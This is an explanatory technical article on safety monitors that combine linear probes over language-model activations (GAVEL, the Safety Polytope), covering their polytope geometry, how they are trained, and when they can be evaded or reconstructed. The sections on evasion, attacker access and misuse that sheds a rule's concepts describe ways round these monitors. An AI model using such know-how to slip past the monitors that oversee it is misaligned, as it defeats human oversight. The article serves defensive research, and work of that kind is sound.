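# Can safety monitors built from several linear probes be evaded or learned?

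## Background: linear probes, combined rules and the two questions

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a running language model and gives a yes or no about one property of the text, for instance whether it contains a threat. Developers use probes as safety monitors largely because they need little extra computation, since they reuse numbers the model already computes. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate that probes use about a million times less computation than monitors that are themselves language models. Developers can combine the answers of several probes into one alarm, and the rule they use to combine them changes how the monitor fails.

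Someone might evade such a monitor by finding a harmful input that sets off no alarm, or might reconstruct the rule that triggers the alarm. Both problems depend on the geometry of the region where several half-spaces intersect. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) recounts computer scientists' attempts since the early 1990s to learn such regions from examples.

### Activations and probes

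A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) give 3,000 to 8,000 numbers as the typical length for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so an activation is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions.

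A linear probe consists of a list of weights w, as long as the activation, and a threshold θ. To score an activation x, the monitor multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The probe fires if w·x > θ. The points where w·x = θ form a flat boundary perpendicular to w, and the points where the probe fires form a half-space on one side of it. Doubling both w and θ doesn't change when the probe fires, so only the direction of w and the position of the boundary matter.

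Developers fit w and θ to labelled examples, such as prompts that people have sorted into harmful and harmless. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, write the same probe as a bias plus a weighted sum, with the bias equal to −θ, and then convert the score into a probability of harm. A 50% cut-off on that probability puts the boundary where the score is zero. A stricter or laxer cut-off moves the boundary but keeps it parallel to the original.

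A prompt of 200 tokens yields 200 activations at a given layer, and the builder must combine them into one verdict. Oldfield and colleagues average the activations and score the average. Because the score is a weighted sum, scoring each token and then averaging would give the same number. McKenzie and colleagues, who read layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, also tried taking the highest score of any token, and averages that weight some tokens more than others. Taking the highest score is a kind of combined rule, since one token above the threshold is enough to raise the alarm.

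### Why a direction might carry a concept

A weighted sum can pick out a concept only if the concept is represented along some direction in activation space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts are represented this way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an activation that lies far along separate directions for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak", and perhaps along one for the Matterhorn.

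*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a formal version, in which the activation h is a sum of concept vectors, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n. Then w·h = w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + w·c_n. If w points along c₁ and is nearly at right angles to the other vectors, the first term dominates and the probe mainly measures the first concept. Any overlap between w and the other vectors adds noise. High dimension helps keep this overlap small, because even random vectors in such a space are nearly at right angles to one another.

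There is real evidence that models represent concepts linearly, but it is uneven. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces the modern idea to older word-embedding models, in which the step from "queen" to "king" roughly matched the step from "woman" to "man". In a later case it describes, researchers pushed Claude 3 Sonnet's activation along a direction tied to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model wrote about the bridge. In another, linear probes on a model trained on moves of the board game Othello reached only 62 to 75% accuracy when telling black pieces from white ones, but 99% when telling "my" pieces from "your" pieces. This matters for monitors because a probe can fail when its developer divides up a concept differently from the way the model does.

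The hypothesis also has counterexamples. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. One set of word embeddings scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is testable only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. This seems the right standard for a monitor, because success with "sentiment" in one model is weak evidence about "extortion" in another. The choice of layer is also unsettled. Most of the studies in their survey find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, but Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, found that later layers did better at sorting safe from unsafe text in a small instruction-tuned model. Across the models they tried, accuracy varied by only about three percentage points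 depending on the layer.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish between two claims. The first is that a probe can decode a concept from the activation, and the second is that the model uses that part of the activation to produce its output. Probing accuracy supports only the first claim. A monitor can work when only the first is true, but if the model doesn't use the direction that the probe reads, the score may stop tracking the model's behaviour on unusual inputs.

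Uehara and colleagues say that representing each concept as a single direction is an oversimplification. They passed Qwen3.5-9B's activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a small number of active features. In that feature space, two flat boundaries per category worked best for 12 of 14 categories of harm. The rule for combining boundaries matters only when there are at least two.

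### Two probes in the plane

Suppose an activation had only two entries, x₁ and x₂. A threat probe fires when x₁ > 2, and a payment probe fires when x₂ > 2. An AND rule raises an alarm only if every probe fires, which would suit a developer trying to detect extortion. An OR rule raises an alarm if any probe fires.

| Activation | Threat probe | Payment probe | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
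| (3, 3) | fires | fires | flagged | flagged |
| (3, 0) | fires | silent | not flagged | flagged |
| (0, 3) | silent | fires | not flagged | flagged |
| (1, 1) | silent | silent | not flagged | not flagged |

Drawn on paper, the region flagged by the AND rule is the quadrant above and to the right of the point (2, 2). This quadrant is the overlap of two half-spaces, so it is an unbounded polytope. Each probe contributes one flat side, or facet. The region is also convex, meaning that a straight line between two flagged points never leaves it. This is because if two points both score above θ on a probe, any point between them has a score between theirs, which is also above θ. The same holds for every probe in the rule.

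The OR rule flags an L-shaped region, which is not convex. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) both raise an alarm, but their midpoint, (1.5, 1.5), does not. The permitted region is a polytope, because an input passes only if no probe fires. This means that w·x ≤ θ for every probe, and the points that satisfy all these inequalities form an intersection of half-spaces. The same reasoning holds for more probes, at any angle and in any number of dimensions.

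Existing systems use both AND and OR rules. Rozenfeld and colleagues write rules over concept detectors, and their phishing rule fires only when the model is both creating content and issuing a suspect instruction. The Safety Polytope, from *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025), treats text as unsafe if it violates any one facet.

An input evades the monitor if it should be flagged but gets a verdict of "not flagged". Both rules flag the point (3, 3), but the AND rule stops flagging it if either probe stops firing, while the OR rule stops only if both do. Adding a third probe to an AND rule can only shrink the flagged region, so it never makes evasion harder. With an OR rule, a third probe can only enlarge that region, which may also cause more false alarms.

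### What "positive" means

Learning theorists call the inside of the intersection "positive". *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (Patel and Vempala, 2026) defines the hidden rule as f(x) = 1 if wᵢ·x > θᵢ for every i, and f(x) = −1 otherwise. This convention carries over directly to an AND rule, where positive means flagged.

For an OR rule, the intersection is the permitted region, so a positive label means permitted. Each probe's weights and threshold change sign, because w·x ≤ θ is the same condition as (−w)·x ≥ −θ. Chen and colleagues label their data this way, with +1 for safe text inside the polytope and −1 for unsafe text outside.

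The phrase "false positive" is ambiguous. People who run monitors use it to mean a false alarm, but when a learning-theory result is applied to an OR rule, it means a harmful input that passed. The terms "false alarm" and "miss" avoid the confusion.

The choice of label hardly matters for learning, because anyone who can learn AND rules from labelled examples can also learn OR rules by flipping every label at the start and the answer at the end. Alman and colleagues cover both, along with mixed rules such as A OR (B AND C), by studying arbitrary yes-or-no functions of k half-spaces. The same swap doesn't work for evasion, because evasion only means getting from flagged to not flagged.

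### Evading a rule and learning it

An attacker evades a monitor by finding one harmful input that passes, but learning the monitor requires a copy of its rule that is right on most inputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) separates the two in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It classifies evasion as a violation of a system's integrity, and model extraction, the attempt to recover information about the model itself, as a compromise of its privacy.

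*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) shows that evading a classifier with one convex side does not require learning its whole boundary. This family of classifiers includes both AND and OR rules. Proving that a rule is hard to learn therefore does not prove that it is hard to evade.

The standard definition of learning is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". The learner receives inputs drawn at random from an unknown source, each labelled by the hidden rule. From these examples it must produce a copy that, with probability at least 1 − δ, disagrees with the hidden rule on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same source. The definition allows some chance of failure because the examples may be unrepresentative. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learner must have at least a 95% chance of producing a copy that errs on no more than 1% of new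 inputs. Theorists ask how many examples and how much computing time the learner needs. In the most demanding version, the learner must succeed whatever the source of inputs.

Suppose a monitor flags one input in a thousand. A "copy" that never flags anything is wrong on only 0.1% of inputs, which meets the 1% target, but it doesn't help an outsider find a harmful input that passes. The learner would have to find the actual boundary if ε were smaller or the source had many more flagged inputs. Anyone who claims to have learned a monitor to 99% accuracy should therefore also report the share of inputs that the monitor flags.

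How far a theorem about learning applies to a monitor also depends on whether it concerns proper learning and whether it allows membership queries. In proper learning, the copy must have the same form as the hidden rule, here an intersection of half-spaces. Otherwise, the learner may return anything that predicts well, such as a polynomial. An outsider who only wants predictions doesn't need the copy to have that form, so a result that rules out only proper learning gives limited assurance against copying. A membership query is a request for the label of a point the learner has chosen. Such queries give the learner more power than random examples do, because it can test points wherever the boundary is in doubt.

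### What an outsider may hold

How close an outsider comes to either goal depends on what the outsider has to work with.

| The outsider has | What the outsider can compute or observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, probes and rule | The verdict on any text, in private | Nothing about the rule |
| Model weights and probes | Every probe's score on any text | How the monitor combines the probes |
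| Model weights only | The activation for any text | Directions, thresholds and rule |
| Verdicts only | One yes or no for each text submitted | The activations and all of the above |
| Nothing | Nothing about the monitor | Even whether a text raised an alarm |

NIST would call the top row white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the system. The fourth and fifth rows are black-box, meaning little or no knowledge of the system and, at most, the ability to submit inputs and see the answers. The rows between are grey-box. The bottom row is realistic, because a monitor that quietly sends alarms to a human reviewer shows the user nothing, whereas one that blocks replies reveals its verdict every time. White-box access may be rare in practice, but it is still worth studying because, as NIST points out, it tests a system against the worst case.

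Some outsiders can both see the monitor's verdicts and get the model's weights, which are public for many models. They can pair each text's activation with its label, which gives them the labelled examples that PAC learning assumes. An outsider who sees only the verdicts has the labels but not the activations they belong to.

Membership queries fit this setting less well. In the theory, the learner can choose any point in the space and receive its label. An outsider can only submit text, which the model turns into an activation, and there may be no text that produces the activation the outsider would have chosen.

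## Writing a rule over separately trained concept detectors

A developer can train detectors for several concepts and then hand-write a rule that combines them. The fullest example is GAVEL, whose phishing rule appeared above. Rozenfeld and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They worked from the premise that harmful behaviour emerges from combinations of smaller patterns.

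An older system, CAST, already combined conditions but kept them broad. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, show how to make a language model refuse when its activation h matches a stored direction for adult content or one for social stereotypes:

refuse if sim(h, proj_adult h) > θ_adult or sim(h, proj_stereotype h) > θ_stereotype

Here proj_adult h is the part of h that lies along the adult-content direction, and sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. In this basic form, each condition depends only on an angle, so it holds inside a cone around the direction and in the cone's mirror image, rather than in a half-space. The rule still combines the conditions with OR. Rozenfeld and colleagues call CAST coarse-grained because its conditions are generic kinds of misuse.

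### From a misuse to an alarm

In GAVEL, the builder starts from one concrete misuse. Rozenfeld and colleagues recommend something as specific as automating a financial scam over the phone, and warn against umbrella categories such as all phone scams. The builder then names the few concepts that make up the misuse, which they call cognitive elements. For a model that poses as a tax authority to frighten people into paying, these are "Threaten" and "Taxation". Each element describes something the model is doing or discussing at a particular token, and a token can carry several or none. The GAVEL experiments used 23 elements: seven kinds of instruction to the user (such as to click a link), three tasks, six behaviours and seven topics.

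Each concept needs example texts for collecting the monitored model's activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues generated these texts with GPT-4.1 and used 300 samples per concept for training. Simply feeding the texts into the monitored model gave activations that matched the concept poorly, so they told the model to think about the concept while revising the text, and recorded the activations of the tokens it wrote.

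They took these activations from the attention step, the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. For Mistral-7B, they joined the activations from layers 13 to 26 into one list. Detectors built on attention outputs caught 95.5% of misuse on average, against 82.3% for those built on another part of the same layers. About half of that gap comes from the racism category, where the share caught rose from 31% to 100%.

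GAVEL's detector is a small recurrent network that reads five tokens at a time and outputs a probability for each concept, which a threshold turns into a yes or no. Every training sample is labelled with a single concept. This lets people build and share the datasets independently, but it also mislabels some texts. For example, the threat "You will regret this unless you pay me" is also an instruction to hand over money, which is a separate concept. The network still learned to recognise overlaps, and in 54% of the dialogues it detected more than one concept on the same token.

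While the model writes, the monitor records which concepts have appeared in a window of recent tokens and evaluates the rule on that record. Rozenfeld and colleagues usually let the window cover the whole conversation, so a threat in the first reply and a mention of tax in the tenth can together raise an alarm. The record doesn't show whether the two were related, so a user who asks about tax deductions and later asks for menacing dialogue for a film villain could satisfy the same rule. The alarm may stop the model, replace its reply or steer its activations. The detector adds about 0.2 milliseconds to the 32 that Mistral-7B takes to generate each token.

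The builder can rewrite a rule without changing the detector, as long as the detector already covers the concepts in the rule. Adding a new concept means adding an output to the shared network and doing more training. A monitor made of linear probes is similar to GAVEL but simpler. Each concept has its own weights and threshold, so the builder can add a probe without changing the others. Rozenfeld and colleagues say that any kind of classifier would fit their framework, but they got their results with the recurrent network, and a set of linear probes might do worse.

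*ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) describes a system closer to linear probes. It defines concepts through the features of a sparse autoencoder, and in the simplest version a concept is present when one feature exceeds a threshold. A feature's value is typically a weighted sum of the activation's entries, with negative results set to zero. The activations in which a concept is present therefore form nearly a half-space, although the system also keeps only the largest features at each token. Users write the rules themselves, for instance that "Bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA" together imply "Golden Gate Bridge".

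### The shape of the flagged region

Four of GAVEL's nine rules show the range of forms. The last column gives the number of plain ANDs needed to write each rule without brackets.

| Misuse | Rule | Plain ANDs |
|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | Threaten AND Taxation | 1 |
| SQL injection (malicious database commands) | SQL Query Crafting AND Incorrect SQL Syntax | 1 |
| Phishing | Create Content AND (Click/Enter OR Provide/Give OR Personal Information) | 3 |
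| Romance scam | Engage Emotionally AND (any of the seven instructions OR Payment Tools) AND (Build Trust OR Masquerade as Human) | 16 |

When linear probes read a single activation, the tax rule flags a polytope. The phishing rule is an AND of ORs, so it flags the union of three polytopes, one for each way of satisfying the bracket. This union is generally not convex. Suppose an activation has three entries, and the probes for Create Content, Click/Enter and Provide/Give fire when the first, second and third entries, respectively, exceed 2. Suppose also that the Personal Information probe does not fire. The points (3, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 3) both satisfy the rule, but their midpoint, (3, 1.5, 1.5), does not, because neither instruction probe fires there.

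Applying a rule over a window of tokens breaks convexity, even when the rule is a plain AND. One example is a two-token conversation scored by the earlier threat and payment probes, which fire when x₁ > 2 and x₂ > 2 respectively.

| Conversation | First token | Second token | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, then payment | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | flagged |
| Payment, then threat | (0, 3) | (3, 0) | flagged |
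| Midpoint of the two | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | not flagged |

The first two conversations raise an alarm although no single token in them satisfies the AND rule. Halfway between them, neither probe fires on either token. An AND of k concepts over n tokens can be satisfied in nᵏ ways, because each concept may fire at any token. Two concepts in a 200-token conversation give 40,000 combinations. Each combination corresponds to a polytope in the space of whole conversations, and the monitor flags the union of these polytopes. A theorem about a single intersection of half-spaces therefore applies directly only if the rule is a pure AND and all its probes read the same activation. A long window also gives each probe more chances to fire by mistake.

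The builder could average the activations over the window before applying the probes, which leaves one activation and restores the polytope. But this changes what the monitor catches. For example, (3, 0) and (0, 3) average to (1.5, 1.5), so a conversation with a threat in one place and a payment in another would pass. Helff and colleagues use token-level evidence for explicit things such as a named city, and an average over the text for qualities such as sarcasm that no single word conveys.

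GAVEL can also give a rule a continuous score, the geometric mean of its concepts' probabilities. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.60 but a geometric mean of 0.20, so one missing concept lowers the score sharply. The score is still less strict than an AND. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.3 give 0.54, which passes a cut-off of 0.5 even though 0.3 is well below it.

If each probability comes from a linear probe through the usual logistic formula, the flagged region for a single activation is still convex. The logarithm of each probability is a concave function of the activation, so the sum of these logarithms is also concave, and the points where a concave function exceeds a cut-off form a convex set. Unlike the strict AND's region, this one has rounded edges, so it is not a polytope.

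### How well the rules detect misuse

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse: phishing, SQL injection, the reinforcement of delusions, anti-LGBTQ content, racist content, election propaganda, and tax, romance and e-commerce scams. For each kind, GPT-4.1 generated 150 misuse conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects, and GPT-5 checked them. The harmless conversations for racism, for example, included questions about the history and culture of particular ethnic groups. Each conversation had 7 to 18 exchanges. The researchers used 50 of the misuse conversations in each category to set thresholds, which left 100 for the test.

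The most informative comparison is with a classifier that reads the same kind of activations but learns each misuse category directly, without concepts or rules. The table gives results on Mistral-7B. AUC is the chance that a random misuse conversation scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy averages the share of misuse conversations flagged and the share of harmless ones not flagged.

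| | GAVEL | Classifier for each misuse |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Misuse caught | 94% | 91% |
| False alarms on related harmless conversations | under 1% | 7% |
| False alarms on UltraChat | 8.8% | 3% |

GAVEL's advantage in balanced accuracy comes almost entirely from two categories. On phishing, the classifier raised false alarms on 35% of the harmless conversations and GAVEL on almost none. On elections, the classifier caught 62% of the misuse and GAVEL 99%. Both average 0.96 balanced accuracy over the other seven categories. The classifier caught more of the tax scams (100% against 86%) and the SQL injection (99% against 89%). These are GAVEL's two lowest detection rates, and both rules are pure ANDs of two concepts, so GAVEL misses a case if either detector fails to fire. But the elections rule is also a pure AND, so the form of the rule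 can't be the whole explanation.

The last row of the table weakens the claim that rules over concepts are more precise. GAVEL flagged about 8.8% of the conversations in UltraChat, a collection of general-purpose chatbot conversations, compared with 0.8% in DialogSum, a set of everyday dialogues. A service with 10,000 conversations a day like those in UltraChat would get about 880 false alarms. The training data may be the cause. Rozenfeld and colleagues count it as an advantage that GAVEL needs no harmless text for training, but without such text the network learned to tell threats only from other concepts on the list, not from ordinary talk. An obvious thing to try would be adding ordinary text as negative examples.

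GAVEL's other weak point is that one language model wrote both the training texts and the test conversations. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) audited detectors that check text against written regulations. It found that a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, could solve four of seven public benchmarks. According to the paper, this happens whenever someone chooses the label before writing the text, because the choice of words then reveals the label. GAVEL's test conversations were written this way, and its comparison has no bag-of-words baseline.

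GAVEL is less likely to be merely recognising words because the harmless conversations in its evaluation share much of their vocabulary with the misuse, and because its detectors also worked in other languages. Trained only on English texts, GAVEL caught between 83% and 98% of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin across four categories, with false alarms at 2% or below. As a further precaution, a builder who relies on generated examples can train a bag-of-words classifier on them and remove those it sorts most confidently, as McKenzie and colleagues did for their probe.

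GAVEL also worked on versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with the same concept datasets and rules, though smaller or weaker models sometimes gave noisier activations. In another test, a tool based on language models wrote the concepts and rules for existing safety datasets without manual help. The resulting monitors caught 76% of phishing requests and 91 to 98% of the political and hateful content. These figures would be more informative with false-alarm rates, since a monitor can catch more harmful content by also flagging more harmless content.

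### Whether harmful conduct can shed its concepts

Rozenfeld and colleagues also tried misuse conversations that diluted or disguised the harmful content. GAVEL caught at least 86% of them in every category and test, except for tax scams in one test, where it caught 71%. GPT-4, which judged the text alone, did about as well as GAVEL on plain conversations but missed many of the disguised ones. These tests altered the text but did not target the concept detectors. Rozenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that someone might try to obtain harmful behaviour without triggering the relevant concepts, but leave such attacks to future work. They expect this to be hard because avoiding the concepts would undermine the harmful plan.

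This argument has some merit, because a tax scam that works by intimidation needs a threat, so a model that never threatens anyone is not carrying out that scam. The argument is weaker for other scams with the same purpose. A fake tax office that promises a refund does not need to threaten anyone, and the tax rule has no alternative to "Threaten". Every concept in an AND rule must therefore be essential to the misuse. The romance rule is safer in this respect, since any of eight concepts can satisfy its first bracket.

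The argument also concerns conduct, while the monitor measures only activations. A conversation may contain a threat that any reader would recognise and still leave the detector below its threshold. GAVEL missed 14% of ordinary tax scams, which suggests that this happens even without any attempt at evasion. In another test, Rozenfeld and colleagues told a model to promote a medical service covertly while pretending to give neutral advice. The rule required healthcare, either deception or promotion, and either trust-building or role-play. It caught 73% of these conversations with 1% false alarms, while GPT-4 caught only 24%. The rule still missed about a quarter of the cases, although its concepts seem close to a definition of the misuse.

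Helff and colleagues tested more directly how well detectors find a concept that the text only implies. They gave models descriptions of trains whose car colours spelled out a country's flag, first naming the colours and then using similes, such as "colored like a tomato" for red. The similes made the activations weaker and spread them over more features. Individual autoencoder features then detected none of the colours, while detectors that pooled several features recovered most of them. Accuracy on the whole task fell from 94% to 86% with Gemma-2-9B and from 75% to 63% with Llama-3.1-8B, even though the similes were not designed to defeat the detectors. This suggests that a concept usually leaves some trace in the activations, but a detector fitted to its most explicit form may miss it.

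### How broad each concept should be

If a concept is too narrow, it covers only a few versions of the conduct, and the builder needs many others to fill the gaps. Rozenfeld and colleagues warn that concepts that are too broad bring back the false alarms of generic misuse classifiers. Their own elections rule comes close to being too broad. It fires on "Create Content" AND "Electoral Politics", with no concept for persuasion or falsehood, so by its wording it covers a neutral article on how to register to vote. That may suit a company that wants its chatbot to avoid elections altogether, but the rule would be a poor detector of propaganda.

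The harm done by an inaccurate detector depends on where its concept appears in the rule. In "Threaten AND Taxation", a threat detector that is too narrow makes the whole rule miss cases, while one that is too broad means that "Taxation" almost alone decides whether the rule fires. In the phishing rule, where OR joins the concepts inside the brackets, a detector that is too narrow does little harm because the other concepts can still satisfy the bracket. One that is too broad can satisfy the bracket almost every time, which reduces the rule to "Create Content". Builders should therefore be most careful about narrow concepts joined by AND and broad ones joined by OR.

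Some projects deliberately choose a broad concept. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe to recognise any "high-stakes" situation, and it flagged a sentence about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit. They suggest combining many concept-specific probes, perhaps more than 50, and note that deception matters more when the stakes are also high. In GAVEL's terms, the broad probe would then be one condition in an AND rule, so the word "emergency" alone would no longer be enough to trigger an alert.

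For some concepts, no choice of width seems to help. Helff and colleagues tested their system on BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories of harm, with rules that marked a text unsafe if it fell into any category. For terrorism, a detector built on one autoencoder feature had a balanced accuracy of 52%, barely better than guessing, but a small decision tree over several features reached 86%. For misinformation about ethics, law and safety, the same change raised it only from 51% to 62%. Helff and colleagues attribute the poor results to a lack of features that match the concept, a problem that rewriting the rule can't fix.

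A detector can also respond to more than the concept it is named for. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted or swapped the written regulation a detector was supposed to apply, accuracy stayed the same for every guard model and probe they tested. The detectors were responding to general signs of wrongdoing. GAVEL's rule is outside its network, so changing the rule changes the verdict, but its concept detectors could also respond too broadly. If the detectors for "Threaten" and "Spreading Hate Speech" both responded to hostility in general, combining them with AND would add little to using either one alone. Builders can check for this by running each detector on the example texts for the other concepts.

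Rozenfeld and colleagues hope that organisations will share concept datasets and rules, much as security teams share malware signatures, although a published rule is no longer secret. Thresholds are harder to share. Sadhu and colleagues found that their probe's direction carried over to new subject areas better than its threshold, and that keeping the threshold fixed raised the false alarm rate to between 77% and 94%. An organisation that adopts someone else's rule should therefore recalibrate the thresholds on its own conversations.

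## Fitting several half-spaces together from safe and unsafe examples

GAVEL's builder has to name the concepts in advance. Chen and colleagues instead fitted all the half-spaces in their OR rule, the Safety Polytope (SaP), at once, using texts labelled only "safe" or "unsafe". Training determines what each half-space detects, so the probes don't come with named concepts.

### The loss, term by term

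SaP builds on an older classifier, the Convex Polytope Machine. Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues, in *Large-Margin Convex Polytope Machine*, designed it for large datasets and tried it on handwritten digits, news articles and malicious web addresses. The machine has K facets, and facet k gives an activation x the score s_k(x) = w_k·x − θ_k, which is positive when that probe fires. Training minimises

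Σ_safe Σ_k max(0, 1 + s_k(x)) + Σ_unsafe max(0, 1 − s_z(x)) + λ Σ_k ‖w_k‖²

The first term penalizes a safe text for each facet on which it scores above −1, because a safe text has to be inside every facet. The second term penalizes an unsafe text using only its score on facet z, where it scores highest, because an unsafe text only has to be outside one facet. This penalty is zero once that score reaches 1.

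The third term keeps the weights small, which widens the gap between the two classes. An activation's distance from a facet's boundary is its score divided by the length of w_k, so a score of 1 means a distance of 1/‖w_k‖. Shorter weight vectors therefore put the same score further from the boundary. (The original machine treats the threshold as one more weight and penalises it too, a detail that the example below ignores.)

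In *Large-Margin Convex Polytope Machine*, Kantchelian and colleagues set out to maximise the sum of the margins of all the facets. Maximising only the smallest margin would have concentrated training on the tightest facet, and the others could have moved without changing the result. But the loss only approximates the sum of margins, and in the published NeurIPS reviews a referee objected that the connection between the two was unclear. The researchers replied that the step is sound for one facet, where it gives the standard support vector machine, and that for several facets they relied on their experiments and an error bound.

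### Which facet should catch an unsafe example

A safe example must be inside every facet, so its label gives the learner information about all of them. An unsafe example is outside at least one facet, but the learner can't tell which from the label. This is the credit assignment problem, which Alman and colleagues trace to work from 1990. The Convex Polytope Machine uses a heuristic, assigning each unsafe example to whichever facet currently gives it the highest score. Alman and colleagues give an algorithm with a guarantee, but it takes far more computing time.

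Four two-dimensional activations are enough to show how the guess can go wrong. Suppose A = (0, 0) and B = (2, 2) are safe, while C = (2, 0) and D = (0, 2) are unsafe. No single half-space separates the two classes, because A and B have the same midpoint as C and D. Two facets can separate them, one firing when x₁ − x₂ > 1 and the other when x₂ − x₁ > 1.

| Activation | Label | Score on facet 1 | Score on facet 2 | Cost |
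|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 0) | safe | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B (2, 2) | safe | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| C (2, 0) | unsafe | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| D (0, 2) | unsafe | −3 | 1 | 0 |

The permitted region is a diagonal strip that contains A and B.

Now suppose training starts with all weights at zero, so that facet 1 scores 0 on every point and facet 2 scores −2. Facet 1 has the higher score on both C and D, so it gets both of them. Each of the four points then costs 1, for a total of 4. Changing facet 1 can't reduce this. Since A + B = C + D, any facet's scores on A and B have the same sum as its scores on C and D, and the four costs add up to at least

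(1 + s(A)) + (1 + s(B)) + (1 − s(C)) + (1 − s(D)) = 4

Small changes to facet 2 don't help either, because no unsafe example is assigned to it. Training is stuck with a monitor that flags nothing, although a perfect one exists. If C were assigned to facet 1 and D to facet 2, each facet would only have to separate one unsafe point from two safe ones. Each of these is an ordinary support vector machine problem, and their solutions are the two facets in the table.

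Kantchelian and colleagues found the same problem on real data. Plain training assigned most of the unsafe-side examples to a few facets and left the rest unused. Their solution uses entropy to measure how evenly the examples are spread across the facets. Entropy is zero when one facet has all the examples and log₂ K when all K facets have equal shares. If it is below a chosen minimum, the algorithm assigns the next example to the best-scoring facet among those that would raise the entropy. In the four-point case, this would assign D to facet 2 after C had gone to facet 1.

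The remedy cut the error rate from 3.69% to 2.82% on news articles and from 0.46% to 0.38% on digits, but barely changed it on web addresses. The researchers acknowledged to the NeurIPS referees that they had only empirical evidence for it. The remedy could also do harm if most unsafe texts really are of one kind, because an even spread would split them among facets needlessly. SaP has a similar entropy term to keep its facets in use.

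With language models, the labels also don't show which tokens are harmful. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure for training such classifiers in *BarrierSteer*, a competing defence that they compare with SaP. People or an automated classifier label a whole response, and every token in it receives that label. If an unsafe response opens with a few harmless words, their activations are labelled unsafe too. The learner therefore has to work out which tokens are harmful as well as which facet should flag them. Using this procedure, Tran and colleagues obtained about 2.75 million labelled activations per model from 320 harmful behaviours and nine attack methods, although for Llama-2-7B fewer than 4% were unsafe.

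### The concept encoder

SaP doesn't apply its half-spaces directly to the model's activations. It first passes each activation h through a concept encoder, a linear layer followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

z = ReLU(Ah + b)

The rule then flags the text if w_k·z > θ_k for any k. Training fits the matrix A and the offsets b along with the facets, and a penalty on the size of the features keeps most of them at zero. This is meant to make each facet depend on a few recognisable features. Chen and colleagues found, according to Uehara and colleagues, that individual facets specialised in different kinds of harm even though the training data had no category labels.

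The permitted region is a polytope in the space of features z, but generally not in the space of raw activations. For example, a single activation h could give two features, z₁ = ReLU(h) and z₂ = ReLU(h − 1), with one facet that fires when z₁ − 2z₂ > 0.5. This facet fires when 0.5 < h < 1.5, so the permitted values of h form two separate intervals rather than one convex region.

| h | z₁ | z₂ | z₁ − 2z₂ | Verdict |
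|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not flagged |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | flagged |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | not flagged |

The facet flags values of h between 0.5 and 1.5 and permits values on either side, so one flat boundary in feature space becomes two boundaries in h. The midpoint of the two permitted feature vectors, (1, 0.5), is also permitted, but no value of h produces it. This can happen because the facet gives z₂ a negative weight. If a facet had no negative weights, its permitted region would also be convex in the raw activations.

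An outsider who has the encoder can compute z for any text and then only has to learn an ordinary intersection of half-spaces. Without the encoder, the hidden rule is a small neural network, so "linear" describes the monitor only loosely, and theorems about intersections of half-spaces don't directly apply. The encoder also holds nearly all of SaP's parameters. Tran and colleagues count 25,673,758 for the version they ran on Qwen2-1.5B, whose activations have 1,536 entries. That total exactly matches 16,384 features and 30 facets, with the facets accounting for only 2% of it.

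### Detecting and steering

Once a facet fires, SaP doesn't just raise an alarm. It looks for the nearest activation h* that satisfies all the facets, and the model continues writing from there:

minimise ‖h − h*‖ subject to h* satisfying every facet

Without an encoder, and with only one violated facet, the corrected point would have a simple formula, h* = h − (s_k(h)/‖w_k‖²) w_k. In the four-point example, C = (2, 0) scores 1 on facet 1, whose weights are (1, −1). The correction moves it to (1.5, 0.5), where the score is exactly zero. With an encoder, SaP has to search for h* by gradient descent at each token it corrects. Tran and colleagues measured 191 milliseconds per corrected token with 100 search steps and 140 with one step. Detection alone is much faster. Uehara and colleagues, using a similar polytope on the same model, needed 0.18 milliseconds per check, excluding the language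 model's own computation.

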